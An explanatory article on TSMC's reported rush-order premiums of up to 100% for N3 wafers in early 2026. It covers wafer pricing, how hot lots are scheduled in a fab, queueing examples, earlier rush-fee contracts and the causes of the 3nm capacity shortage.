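# Rush-order premiums of up to 100% for TSMC wafers in early 2026

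## What TSMC sells and how customers book it

In January 2026 the technology press reported that some customers of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, were paying up to twice the normal price for faster production. The claim came from Gokul Hariharan, who covers TSMC at the bank JPMorgan. *TSMC's Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay*, an article by Zuhair on the hardware site Wccftech, linked the payments to demand for artificial intelligence (AI) chips and noted that JPMorgan had named no customer.

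The industry calls such priority production a hot run. The extra charge, or rush premium, is a percentage of the normal price, so a 100% premium doubles the price. Paying this way is unusual at TSMC, where customers ordinarily plan with the company years ahead and prices change by small, negotiated amounts.

### The foundry model

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987, is a foundry, which means it manufactures chips that other companies have designed. It sells no chips under its own name, and presents this in its annual report for 2025 as a guarantee that it never competes with its customers. Using a foundry allows a company such as Nvidia to sell chips without owning a chip factory, or "fab". In 2025, TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, and companies headquartered in North America supplied 75% of its revenue.

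TSMC's ten largest customers brought in 76% of its revenue in 2024, up from 68% in 2022, according to the newsletter TechSoda, citing TSMC's previous annual report. TSMC did not name the two largest, which accounted for 22% and 12%, but TechSoda's editor took them to be Apple and Nvidia. TSMC's *Form 20-F* (2025), its yearly filing with the US securities regulator, lists some of its customers, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Amazon's cloud division and Intel, which also competes with TSMC. Google's orders reach TSMC largely through partners such as Broadcom, which help Google develop its own AI chips, called TPUs.

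Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are both AI accelerators, chips for training or running AI models. *TSMC Stock Can Keep Winning From AI, J.P. Morgan Says*, a Barron's article by Clark, described TSMC as the main supplier to Nvidia and all its major competitors, including AMD and Broadcom. Rivals in the accelerator market therefore compete for the same supply when TSMC runs short of capacity.

### Wafers and process generations

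TSMC sells by the wafer, a silicon disc that measures 300 mm across for modern chips. Machines build up patterned layers on the disc in hundreds of steps, until it carries many copies of the same chip. A wafer has room for several hundred phone processors but only a few dozen of the largest AI accelerators, so an accelerator designer needs many more wafers for the same number of chips.

A process generation, or node, is the complete manufacturing recipe for a wafer. TSMC labels its generations N7, N5, N3 and N2, from older to newer. The numbers refer to nanometres and once described a physical dimension. They are now mainly names, but a lower number still means smaller transistors and usually a faster or more efficient chip. Each generation includes several variants. N3, which entered volume production in 2022, has since gained variants including N3E and N3P for phones and high-performance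 computing, and N3X for high-performance computing alone. TSMC uses "high-performance computing" for a broad group of products, from AI accelerators and server processors to PC and games-console chips.

The N3 generation matters most for the rush premiums. It supplied 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and 30% in the second quarter of 2026. N2 had entered volume production by then but contributed only 3%.

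A customer cannot easily move an N3 design to another manufacturer, because engineers design a chip around the details of one manufacturing process. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 15 January, that designers need two to three years to make full use of a complicated modern technology. He said it then takes another one to two years to bring the approved product up to volume. *Analysis of TSMC's Top Ten Investor Questions* (2026), Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn's account of a JPMorgan note of 24 March, says that changing foundries takes three to five years. This is the sum of Wei's two ranges, so it may well repeat TSMC's own figures.

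In the same note, JPMorgan judged Intel and Samsung to be about a generation behind TSMC, with Intel's 18A comparable to N3E and Samsung's 2-nanometre process roughly level with TSMC's 3-nanometre process. If so, a designer starting a new chip could have found something like N3 elsewhere. That option was not open to a designer with a finished N3 product and orders to fill, which is the more relevant case for rush fees.

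Buyers try to remind TSMC that it has competitors. In an interview published by In Practise, *TSMC* (2026), an anonymous executive from the buying side recalled arranging for TSMC's visitors to Qualcomm to see Samsung and Intel sales teams in the lobby. The executive called this theatrics and thought price was a stronger lever on older processes, where more foundries compete.

### How customers reserve capacity

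Booking begins when customers show TSMC their product roadmaps and production plans for several years ahead. By January 2026 TSMC was engaging with them at least two to three years in advance. It compares their plans with its own estimate of the whole market and also talks to its customers' customers, which for AI chips are mostly the large cloud companies. Planning starts this early because the work takes so long. Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes more than five years to develop a technology and product, prepare the capacity and reach high volume.

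TSMC has good reason to be careful about how much it builds. According to its 2024 annual report, it owns most of its factories, and a significant portion of its operating costs stays the same whether or not customers fill them. When utilisation falls, meaning that factories produce a smaller share of their rated output, TSMC spreads those fixed costs over fewer wafers. This lowers its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, including wear on the machines. Gross margin was 62.3% in the fourth quarter of 2025, and TSMC named higher utilisation as one reason for the increase from the previous quarter.

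According to TSMC's Form 20-F, foundry customers generally do not place purchase orders far in advance because chip technology changes too quickly. Some customers who want more certainty sign agreements to pay TSMC up front in return for a specified amount of capacity. TechSoda put these prepayments at NT$291.1 billion (about US$9 billion) for 2024, equal to a tenth of TSMC's revenue that year. TSMC later refunds the money or credits it against the customer's bills, on terms agreed between them. A prepayment therefore works like a deposit, giving the customer a firmer claim on volume without necessarily changing the price of each wafer.

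By early 2026 the planning system had fallen behind demand. On the January call, Wei described capacity as "very tight" and said cloud companies had told TSMC that its silicon was the bottleneck in their AI construction. Some of them were asking TSMC directly for capacity, although they buy many of their chips from TSMC's customers. TSMC raised its capital budget for 2026 to between $52 billion and $56 billion, from the $40.9 billion it spent in 2025. The increase could do little for anyone who wanted chips that spring. JPMorgan expected that spending on the most advanced processes might not produce usable capacity until 2028 at the earliest. In the meantime, TSMC converted N5 equipment to N3 and ran its existing lines harder.

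### What a wafer costs

TSMC does not publish wafer prices, and it told the Taipei newsletter Culpium that it "does not comment on pricing" (*TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*). The figures in circulation are analysts' estimates or buyers' recollections.

TSMC and its customers appear to settle prices for the most advanced processes about once a year. According to JPMorgan, they negotiated a 6% to 10% rise in the third quarter of 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. More customers were also choosing contracts that set prices for several years. The executive in the In Practise interview described quarterly meetings and a "not to exceed" price that the buyer hoped to lower. For planning, the executive assumed that prices would fall by 2% a quarter. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the rise JPMorgan reported, and it probably reflects older processes or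 an easier market.

JPMorgan's March 2026 note gives a price of roughly $26,000 to $30,000 for an N3 wafer used in high-performance computing. The note mentions this price only in passing, in a comparison with the cost of optical components, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. It fits the progression of prices that the In Practise executive remembered for earlier generations.

| Process | Approximate price per wafer | Source |
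|---|---|---|
| 28 nm and older | below $3,000 | In Practise |
| 12 to 16 nm | $4,000 | In Practise |
| 7 nm | $9,000 | In Practise |
| 5 nm | $17,000 | In Practise |
| N3, high-performance computing | $26,000 to $30,000 | JPMorgan, via Wallstreetcn |

By a rough estimate, N3 wafers cost far more than TSMC's average wafer. In 2025 TSMC had revenue of $122 billion, including packaging and other services, and capacity for more than 17 million wafers, counting smaller wafers as fractions of a 300 mm one. That is at most about $7,200 per wafer of capacity.

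On JPMorgan's range, a 50% premium would raise the price of an N3 wafer to $39,000–$45,000, and a 100% premium would raise it to $52,000–$60,000. Both increases are far larger than the yearly rise of 6% to 10%. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said on the January call that pricing would remain "strategic, not opportunistic", which suggests that TSMC did not intend to raise its normal prices with every shortage. If normal prices don't rise when demand exceeds supply, customers cannot simply outbid one another for capacity, and TSMC has to decide how much each one gets. A rush service is one of the few ways a customer can offer more money and get something for it within months.

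### More wafers, earlier wafers and packaging

A rush order gets the customer its wafers sooner. A factory moves wafers between machines in lots, usually of up to 25, each in a sealed container. Cycle time, the period from a wafer's start to its finish in the factory, runs to months for an advanced chip, partly because lots spend much of that time waiting for machines. In a hot run, the customer's lots get priority at each step and wait less. A super hot run is faster and more expensive, with near-absolute priority. Wccftech's *TSMC’s ‘Chip-for-Vaccine’ Swap To Delay Integrated Circuit Chip Production*, published during the 2021 car-chip shortage, described the same priority levels at TSMC, with normal runs the lowest. SemiMedia's *TSMC shortens lead time for automotive chips* (2021) relayed a Nikkei report that super hot runs could shorten the production cycle by up to half.

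JPMorgan's range implies a normal price of $650,000 to $750,000 for a full lot of 25 N3 wafers. A customer that pays double spends $1.3 million to $1.5 million for the same 25 wafers. Rush orders add no machines to the factory, so other customers' lots wait longer while the urgent ones, called hot lots, go ahead of them. In *Durations of process steps*, a discussion on the industry forum SemiWiki, engineers described hot lots as disruptive to the whole line but disagreed about how severe the loss was.

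A customer that wants more wafers over the year, rather than faster delivery, needs a larger share of TSMC's capacity, which it seeks through forecasts, prepayments and negotiation. Suppose a chip designer has reserved 12,000 wafers for 2026. A rush order might bring 1,000 of them forward from June to April, but the designer would still get 12,000 for the year unless TSMC also agreed to start more.

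News reports often conflated paying for more wafers with paying to get them sooner. Zuhair's article described payment for expedited production, but its headline referred to customers paying a premium to "secure allocation", which implies volume. The two can look alike over a short period, because a company that gets its June wafers in April has more chips to sell in the second quarter. But JPMorgan's claim about expedited orders does not support a literal reading of the headline, in which TSMC was auctioning its capacity at double the price.

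Customers buy packaging in addition to wafers, and it has its own shortage. AI accelerators need very fast access to memory, which TSMC provides with CoWoS, a packaging technology that joins one or more processor chips to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Packaging happens after the wafer is finished, on separate equipment, and TSMC outsources some of the steps. Advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, up from about 8% in 2024.

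CoWoS capacity can by itself limit the supply of accelerators. In January 2026, JPMorgan raised its forecast for Google's TPUs to 3.7 million units for the year, citing the expansion of CoWoS as a main reason, according to Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026). A customer that pays for a hot run therefore also needs a packaging slot when the wafers are finished, or they will come out early and wait to be packaged.

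## How a hot run moves through the factory

Machines process an urgent lot no faster than any other. The time a hot run saves therefore depends on how long ordinary wafers wait in queues.

### The ordinary route

Each layer of a chip is made in a similar series of steps. Machines clean the wafer, deposit material on it and coat it with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the film, using a plate called a mask. Other machines then etch away part of the surface, strip off the film and inspect the result. The order and details vary, but the lot repeats the cycle for the next layer, often on machines already used for earlier layers.

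*Flow Shop Scheduling with Stochastic Reentry* (2026), a mathematical study, treats each pass as a loop, with the number of loops depending on the chip's design. A lot on its tenth layer may therefore queue at the same lithography machine as lots on their second or fiftieth. Both an urgent lot and the lots it overtakes compete for machines in this way dozens of times.

A wafer can need up to 1,400 process steps, according to a 2021 text by the US Semiconductor Industry Association that EMSNow reposted. Researchers often test scheduling methods on SMT2020, a simulated factory with 1,314 machines. Its products need 242 to 583 steps each, according to *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025).

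*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) divides cycle time into processing, waiting and transport. Waiting is the largest part, according to an article on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. The article's author works for a chip company but not in manufacturing. It quotes Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, who said in 2017 that factories took 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer on average and that the best took 0.8. At one day per layer, a chip with 80 mask layers takes about 11 and a half weeks.

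Published cycle times for advanced processes are in line with this:

- **16 nm:** Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026), a timetable for customers that share wafers, allows 85 days from tape-out (the release of a finished design for manufacturing) on 7 April to estimated shipment on 1 July. It warns that another one to three weeks may be necessary.
- **N5:** SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023* (2021) put the cycle time at about three months.
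- **N3:** SemiAnalysis expected a much longer cycle than for N5. Wei had just told investors that N3 would enter mass production in the second half of 2022 but bring in revenue only in early 2023, because the wafers took so long to finish.
- **Advanced processes in general:** The Semiconductor Industry Association gave a range of 14 to 20 weeks, against an average of 12 weeks for all wafers.

TSMC does not appear to have published an expedited cycle time for N3. The best available comparison is from 2021, when SemiMedia reported that super hot runs could cut the cycle for most car chips from 40–50 days to 20–25 days or less. Those chips mostly use older and simpler processes. If the same halving applied to a cycle of 14 to 20 weeks, a super hot run would take 7 to 10 weeks. This estimate is rough and probably optimistic, because SemiMedia gave 50% as the maximum saving.

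Such a saving is possible only if waiting and transport normally take up at least half the cycle, because even the most urgent lot needs its full processing time. Most hot lots still do some waiting. In the SMT2020 simulations reported in *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two groups of hot lots took about 35% longer than their theoretical minimum.

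### What priority changes

When a machine becomes free, the factory's dispatching system chooses the next lot from the queue. The simplest rule is first come, first served, but large factories weigh many other factors, including each lot's priority. TSMC runs some of its scheduling calculations on Nvidia's H200 GPUs, according to a 2026 article on IT-Online. A factory can change a lot's priority without altering the wafers or their route. Factories sometimes turn ordinary lots into hot ones partway through production, according to a 2018 newsletter from FabTime, a company that sells cycle-time software. In principle, then, a customer could pay to speed up wafers that are already in the factory.

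FabTime divides hot lots into two kinds. "Front of the line" lots go to the head of each queue, but the factory does not hold machines idle or interrupt set-ups for them. For "hand carry" lots, staff may hold machines empty before the lot arrives, and often one person on each shift is responsible for moving it along. Factories have their own names for these lots, including "ambulance lots" and "CEO lots".

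Two Intel engineers, DeJong and Wu (2002), in *Simulating the Transport and Scheduling of Priority Lots in Semiconductor Factories*, described three levels of priority. They differ in how far the factory departs from its most efficient way of working:

| Priority level | Treatment at each machine |
|---|---|
| Third | The lot joins the next batch or run |
| Second | The machine may also start a smaller batch or break off a run of similar lots |
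| First | The factory also reserves machines further along the route |

Some machines, such as furnaces, process several lots at once. If a furnace with room for four lots starts with only one urgent lot, three places go unused. Other machines work most efficiently on a run of similar lots, which engineers call a cascade. Interrupting a cascade for an urgent lot can mean setting the machine up twice, once for that lot and again for the lots it displaced.

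Reserving a machine wastes more capacity, because the machine sits idle until the lot arrives. DeJong and Wu's model included this idle time and gave priority lots first claim on transport. Automated vehicles carry lots between machines in a modern factory, and the model assigned the best vehicle to the highest-priority lot and moved that lot to the front of any queue for a robot or loading port.

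TSMC's hot run probably resembles FabTime's front-of-the-line treatment, and its super hot run probably resembles the hand-carry kind. This is an inference from the general descriptions, since TSMC's exact rules are not public.

Neither kind of lot would normally interrupt a wafer that a machine is already processing. An interruption might require another set-up or even destroy the product, according to lecture notes from TU Eindhoven. An urgent lot therefore has to wait for the current job to finish, unless the factory has kept the machine free.

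In 2021, SemiMedia's sources said that super hot runs made equipment less efficient, raised production costs and could reduce yield, the share of chips that work. Wccftech said they could also damage equipment. Idle machines and extra set-ups explain the lower efficiency and higher costs. The evidence for lower yield and equipment damage is weaker, because neither outlet gave figures or explained how they would happen.

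### A queueing example

Queueing theory shows why priority is so valuable in a busy factory. In a simple model, one machine processes one lot at a time. Lots arrive at random, each takes one unit of time on average, and the machine is busy 95% of the time.

If the machine takes lots in order of arrival, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which Technion's *Priority Queues* (2014) sets out, gives the average wait:

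W = S × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + C²)/2

Here S is the average processing time, ρ is utilisation and C² measures how much processing times vary. With exponentially distributed times, a common assumption for highly variable work, C² is 1. At 95% utilisation, the average wait is 0.95/0.05, or 19 times S. If every lot took the same time, C² would be 0 and the wait would be 9.5 times S.

Now suppose that some lots have priority but cannot interrupt a job in progress. R is the average time an arriving lot waits for the current job to finish, counting zero if the machine is idle. It equals ρ × S × (1 + C²)/2, or 0.95 in this example. ρ₁ is the share of the machine's time that goes to priority lots. If 10% of lots have priority, ρ₁ is 0.095.

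Lecture notes by Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derive the two waiting times. A priority lot waits for the current job and then for any priority lots already in the queue. The work in those lots averages ρ₁ × W₁, so W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁, which gives:

W₁ = R/(1 − ρ₁)

An ordinary lot waits for the current job and for every lot ahead of it, including priority lots that arrive later and overtake it. Adding up this work gives:

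W₂ = R/[(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)]

At 95% utilisation with 10% priority, W₁ is 0.95/0.905, or about 1.05. W₂ is 20 times as long, at about 21.0. The same formulas give the other rows in this table:

| Utilisation | Share with priority | Wait without priority system | Priority lots' wait | Other lots' wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 19 | 1.05 | 21.0 |
| 95% | 30% | 19 | 1.33 | 26.6 |
| 95% | 50% | 19 | 1.81 | 36.2 |
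| 80% | 10% | 4 | 0.87 | 4.35 |
| 50% | 10% | 1 | 0.53 | 1.05 |

In every row, the average wait across all lots is the same as it would be without priority. In the first row, for example, a tenth of the lots wait 1.05 units and the rest wait 21.0, which averages to 19. The machine finishes the same amount of work in a different order. Jason Wang, co-president of the Taiwanese foundry UMC, made this point during the car-chip shortage, when UMC's factories were already full. He said adding capacity was hard and called the effort "more about re-prioritising", according to a Reuters report in NDTV (2021).

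Priority saves far more time when the factory is nearly full. It cuts a lot's wait by about 18 time units at 95% utilisation, about 3 at 80% and less than half a unit at 50%. A foundry with half-empty factories would therefore have little extra speed to sell to customers.

As more customers buy priority, priority lots begin to wait for one another. Their wait rises from 1.05 to 1.81 units as their share of lots grows from 10% to 50%, and it would return to 19 if every lot had priority. But the gap between priority and ordinary lots widens, from about 20 units at a 10% share to about 34 at 50%. Each customer that pays slows the ordinary service, which gives the remaining customers more reason to pay.

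### What one machine leaves out

The example exaggerates how much time a real hot run saves. In it, a priority lot's total time, including processing, falls from 20 units to about 2, a cut of roughly 90%. The 2021 reports on super hot runs claimed a reduction of at most 50%.

One reason is that factories usually have several machines for the same job, so each lot can go to whichever is free first. Technion gives a version of the priority formula for identical machines. With ten machines at 95% utilisation, the average wait is about 1.7 units, compared with 19 for one machine. If 10% of lots have priority, they wait about 0.09 units and the others about 1.8. Priority saves much less time here because there was less waiting to remove.

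Real machines are less interchangeable than this formula assumes. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) notes that some machines in a group may be unable to perform an operation, and that processing times can differ between machines. For a given lot, a group of ten may behave more like several smaller groups. Waiting times also vary along the route, because the bottleneck machines are almost fully used while others have spare capacity.

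The example also understates the harm that priority can do, because its machine never stands idle while lots are waiting and takes no time to switch between products. A factory that holds machines for urgent lots loses some of their working time. If the machine in the example lost 2% of its available time, doing the same work in the remaining 98% would raise its effective utilisation to about 97% and the average wait from 19 units to about 32. If it lost 5%, it would have no slack left and the queue would grow without limit.

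A factory could also shorten the wait for all wafers by starting fewer of them. By the same arithmetic, cutting the machine's utilisation from 95% to 90% would reduce the average wait from 19 units to 9. But TSMC would give up output that customers badly want while still paying for the equipment. A hot run gives a few customers a shorter cycle without giving up that output, as long as the factory does not lose too much machine time to it.

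### Evidence from simulated factories

DeJong and Wu simulated an Intel factory running close to its limit and added top-priority lots one at a time. The factory held machines free for each one starting three hours before it arrived. Even a single top-priority lot slowed the ordinary ones. Total output stayed about the same with up to three, then fell to 96% of its normal level with four and 92% with five. The engineers attributed the loss to idle machines and undersized batches.

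The study does not give the total number of lots in the factory, so its results cannot be converted into a safe percentage of urgent lots. The factory was also far simpler than one making N3 wafers. Still, the study shows that output losses can start suddenly. The first three urgent lots delayed other lots but barely reduced the factory's output, while the fourth and fifth each reduced it by about four percentage points.

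Older studies also found that hot lots delay ordinary ones. In *Trade-offs in cycle time management* (1992), Ehteshami, Petrakian and Shabe simulated a factory with growing shares of hot lots. The average cycle time of the other lots and its variation both rose sharply. Greater variation makes delivery dates harder to predict, so customers must accept more late deliveries or keep more chips in stock. In *Modeling the effect of hot lots in semiconductor manufacturing systems* (1997), Narahari and Khan used a mathematical model that included repeated visits to the same machines and also found "severe effects" on regular lots.

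Neuner, Haeussler and colleagues (2022), in *Putting a Price Tag on Hot Lots and Expediting in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, asked when priority was worth its cost. They simulated a small factory with 11 work centres and three products, with the bottleneck, lithography, at about 90% or 95% utilisation. In each scenario, none, 20% or 40% of the orders were urgent, with much earlier due dates than the rest. They ran each scenario 100 times, for 1,000 simulated days after a warm-up period, and added up the costs of unfinished wafers, finished stock and late deliveries.

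At 95% utilisation with 20% urgent orders, giving those orders priority cut their costs by 67% and raised the costs of the others by 17%. Total costs fell by about 4%, because delays to urgent orders were the most expensive. With 40% urgent orders at the same utilisation, the total saving was no longer statistically significant, and the researchers advised against expediting.

They also calculated how much extra profit an urgent order would have to bring in to cover the costs of accepting it, before any expediting. The required profit was about 20% of the model's daily charge for a late lot at 90% utilisation, and about 93% at 95% utilisation. These percentages are not comparable with TSMC's rush premiums, which are shares of the wafer price. But the five-point rise in utilisation made urgent orders more than four times as costly to accept, so a foundry has reason to charge more for them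 when it is busy.

Priority can work for a single important lot. FabTime described a large factory that set a maximum queue time for hand-carry lots, limited their number and used automatic alerts to track them. The first lot of a critical new product had been 14 days behind schedule but shipped early. FabTime supplied the tracking software and helped design the procedure, so this is a vendor's account of its own success with one lot.

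### Why factories limit hot lots

FabTime advises most factories to keep front-of-the-line lots to 5–10% of the wafers in production, and says 5% is a common target. For hand-carry lots, which get higher priority, it recommends no more than one or two in the factory at a time. The 10% share that JPMorgan reported for TSMC is at the top of FabTime's range for front-of-the-line lots.

The first limit mainly protects other customers. FabTime estimates how much longer ordinary lots wait by multiplying their waiting time by 1/(1 − ρ₁), a factor from the queueing formula. At 85% utilisation, the factor is about 1.04 when 5% of lots are hot, 1.09 at 10% and 1.27 at 25%. FabTime calls this estimate a lower bound because it assumes hot lots cause no additional set-ups, small batches or idle time.

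Suppose an ordinary N3 lot takes 16 weeks and spends half of that time waiting. At 95% utilisation, a 10% share of hot lots would add about six days to that time, and a 30% share would add a little over three weeks. The ordinary lot's customer would receive the same number of wafers, but later, and without compensation unless its contract provided for it.

Hand-carry lots have a much lower limit because they can interfere with one another as well as with ordinary production. If two of them need the same machine at the same time, one has to wait. FabTime also warns that staff stop treating urgent lots as urgent when there are too many of them. The right number is hard to calculate. INFICON's *New Metric*, a later article on hot lots, says even simulations cannot accurately capture the impact of hand-carry lots, because so much depends on each factory's rules.

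A large foundry might be able to handle more than one or two, since it can spread the disruption across more machines. It could also set some machines aside for urgent work. FabTime considers this rare and notes that the reserved machines may stand idle while queues build up at the others.

These limits also help explain why rush service can become so expensive. When demand rises, a factory near its cap on hot runs cannot sell many more of them, so it has to turn some customers away or raise the premium until fewer ask.

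## Earlier rush fees and the shortage of 3nm wafers, 2021 to 2025

Foundries were selling priority at least 20 years before AI chips filled TSMC's N3 lines. They usually keep the fees confidential, but some older contracts are public because companies filed them with the US securities regulator.

### Rush fees in published contracts

In 2006 LSI Logic, a US chip company, sold its factory in Gresham, Oregon, to Semiconductor Components Industries, a subsidiary of ON Semiconductor, and agreed to keep buying wafers from it. The companies' *Wafer Supply and Test Services Agreement* set out two faster services. A "Hot Lot" had second priority in the factory, and a "Super Hot Lot" had first priority and the shortest cycle time. LSI paid a fee for each, on the same basis for every process. The public copy omits the amounts.

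The factory allowed LSI a fixed number of hot and super hot lots at one time, and LSI could start another whenever one finished. LSI could also buy priority for only some of a lot's steps and pay in proportion, which let it speed up wafers already in production. If a lot missed its promised date, LSI owed no rush fee, so the factory also had a financial reason to limit urgent lots.

SpecialtySemi and Conexant's *Wafer Supply and Services Agreement* (2002) also has a clause on expedited services. The agreement covered a factory in Newport Beach, California, that now belongs to the foundry Tower Semiconductor. Tower charged 50% over the lot price for "HOT" priority and 100% for "SUPERHOT" in a May 2025 quotation, which the University of Central Florida posted with its purchasing records (UCF, 2025).

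JPMorgan later reported the same range, 50% to 100%, for TSMC. But Tower was quoting for prototypes on smaller, 200 mm wafers, where the premium raises the total cost by a smaller percentage. The university's lot of 10 wafers cost $20,000 after a discount, and the masks and design support cost another $140,000. Doubling the lot price would have raised the bill from $160,000 to $180,000, an increase of 12.5%. In volume production, wafers make up most of what a customer pays the foundry, so a 100% premium comes much closer to doubling the bill.

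Tower's prices suggest that a 100% premium for the highest priority can be an ordinary list price and does not by itself indicate a severe shortage. JPMorgan's claim about TSMC was more unusual for the scale of rush orders, which it put at about 10% of N3 production. Tower described its priority slots as "very limited", guaranteed none of them, and considered each request only when the lot started.

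The *Master Semiconductor Foundry and Technology Transfer Agreement* (2005) between TSMC and Spansion, a flash-memory company, included a surcharge for extra volume. TSMC agreed to supply up to 120% of the wafers that Spansion had firmly forecast for a quarter. If Spansion bought more than that, it paid the base price plus half of its operating profit on the additional wafers. The contract defined this profit as the revenue from a wafer minus the base price, the costs of packaging and testing, and 25% of the revenue.

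If Spansion earned $4,000 from a wafer with a base price of $1,500 and spent $500 on packaging and testing, the profit under the formula would be $1,000. TSMC would receive $500 of that profit, which would add a third to its base price. Unlike a rush premium, the surcharge therefore rose with the value of the chips to the customer.

In the same contract, TSMC promised that in a shortage it would give Spansion the same priority as other customers that relied on TSMC alone, "without regard to wafer pricing". TSMC has therefore at times ruled out giving scarce capacity to whoever paid most, although a 20-year-old agreement with one customer cannot show how it allocated N3 wafers in 2025.

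### The Chinese orders of July 2024

During the 2021 shortage, SemiMedia and Wccftech described TSMC's super hot runs as a way to speed up production of car chips. The service was in the news again in 2024 because Chinese companies were stockpiling chips.

TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Received Urgent Orders from Chinese Clients* (2024), published on 26 July, said that Chinese customers were ordering more super hot runs and were willing to pay up to 40% extra. It attributed the rush to tension between the US and China and to uncertainty about the coming US presidential election. It named three companies as possible buyers:

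- **Bitmain**, which makes bitcoin-mining machines
- **T-Head**, the chip design unit of the internet company Alibaba
- **Sanechips**, the chip subsidiary of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, took the story from the Taiwanese site Technews, which cited the Chinese outlet ijiwei. The original sources were anonymous and said only that the orders might come from the three companies. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, also reported a 40% premium and attributed it to "industry sources". These may have been the same people, so the second report adds little confirmation.

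The timing at least makes the story plausible. The Semiconductor Industry Association gave a cycle time of 14 to 20 weeks for advanced wafers, so a lot started on 26 July would have finished between 1 November and 13 December. If a super hot run had halved that time, the wafers would have been ready between mid-September and early October, well before the US election on 5 November. A company that feared new export restrictions could reasonably have paid to get the wafers sooner, even if it had no immediate use for the chips.

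TrendForce also noted that Chinese customers accounted for 16% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2024, up from 9% in the first. A 40% rush premium on every wafer would have raised their share only to about 12%, assuming that they bought the same wafers and TSMC's other revenue held steady. Most of the increase must therefore have come from more wafers or more expensive types of wafer. That fits with stockpiling, but it doesn't show how many customers paid rush premiums.

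The 40% premium reported in 2024 was lower than the 50% to 100% that JPMorgan reported in November 2025. The difference is weak evidence that TSMC raised the price of the same service, because the figures came from different sources and the 2024 reports did not specify a manufacturing process. A higher price would still make sense in a worse shortage.

### How N3 became scarce

In its July 2024 article, TrendForce cited earlier reports that Apple and Nvidia were competing for N3 capacity and that orders would fill it through 2026. It said TSMC planned to raise its N3 capacity to 130,000 wafers a month and its 4- and 5-nanometre capacity to between 160,000 and 170,000.

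Until then, phone chips and AI accelerators had mostly used different generations of TSMC's manufacturing process. Phone designers moved to each new process early, while Nvidia usually stayed one or two generations behind, according to Chen (2025), in *Why Is Jensen Huang Getting Nervous About TSMC’s 3nm Shortage?*. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, used a 4-nanometre process. Accelerators took up older lines as phone chips moved to newer ones, which spread demand across TSMC's factories.

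The pattern broke down when accelerators moved to N3 before phone chips had left it. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, a summary of research by SemiAnalysis, said nearly every major accelerator family would move to N3 in 2026. These included new chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, as well as Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. N2 was only about to enter mass production in late 2025, so it could not yet take over much of the phone chip production.

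Phone and accelerator designers were now competing for the same wafers. SemiAnalysis calculated that if TSMC gave a quarter of its phone customers' N3 wafers to accelerators, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs.

TSMC had also invested too little to serve both groups. SemiAnalysis dated the start of the AI construction boom to late 2022 and noted that TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. TSMC's spending decisions in 2023 and 2024 largely determined how many N3 wafers it could make in 2025 and 2026.

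SemiAnalysis regarded this as a serious misjudgement of demand. That judgement was made with hindsight, and TSMC would have had to pay for any unused factories itself. An analyst who spoke to Chen summed up the company's attitude as "Who knows how long this boom will really last?"

The same analyst said TSMC had not expected the increase in demand. The analyst surveyed the company's capacity plans in September and October 2025 and found no sign that it had prepared. Around that time, the large US cloud companies said they were short of computing power and would spend more on it. Chen also pointed to OpenAI's contracts with Nvidia and AMD, part of plans to spend more than $1.4 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030.

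According to TrendForce, customers were already expected to fill N3 capacity through 2026 more than a year before the shortage. If so, the shortage cannot have been a complete surprise. TSMC probably knew that N3 would be full but underestimated how much more its customers would want.

### Estimates of the shortfall

On 7 November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, toured TSMC's N3 factory in Tainan, southern Taiwan. The next day, when reporters asked about the purpose of Huang's trip, C.C. Wei answered first, saying "He asks for wafers."

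Fudzilla's *TSMC squeezes chip supply as AI giants fight for N3 capacity* (11 November 2025) cited a JPMorgan report that Nvidia had asked TSMC to raise N3 production to 160,000 wafers a month, but that JPMorgan expected no more than 140,000 to 145,000 by the end of 2026. Sohail's *TSMC’s 3nm Capacity Will Almost Reach Its Limit By 2026, Analysts Say* gave the same numbers, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times. In both accounts, the 160,000 wafers are TSMC's total N3 output for all customers, and Nvidia would receive only part of it.

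On these figures, TSMC would fall short of Nvidia's request by 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month, or 9% to 13%. This is only a rough guide to unmet demand. Chen's industry sources said Jensen Huang was trying to reserve far more capacity than Nvidia needed, to keep it from competitors. The shortfall figure may also leave out some of what other customers wanted.

The capacity estimates were uncertain too. Sohail recalled an earlier estimate that N3 production would reach 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. JPMorgan's forecast for the end of 2026 was at least 15,000 lower, a difference as large as the shortfall.

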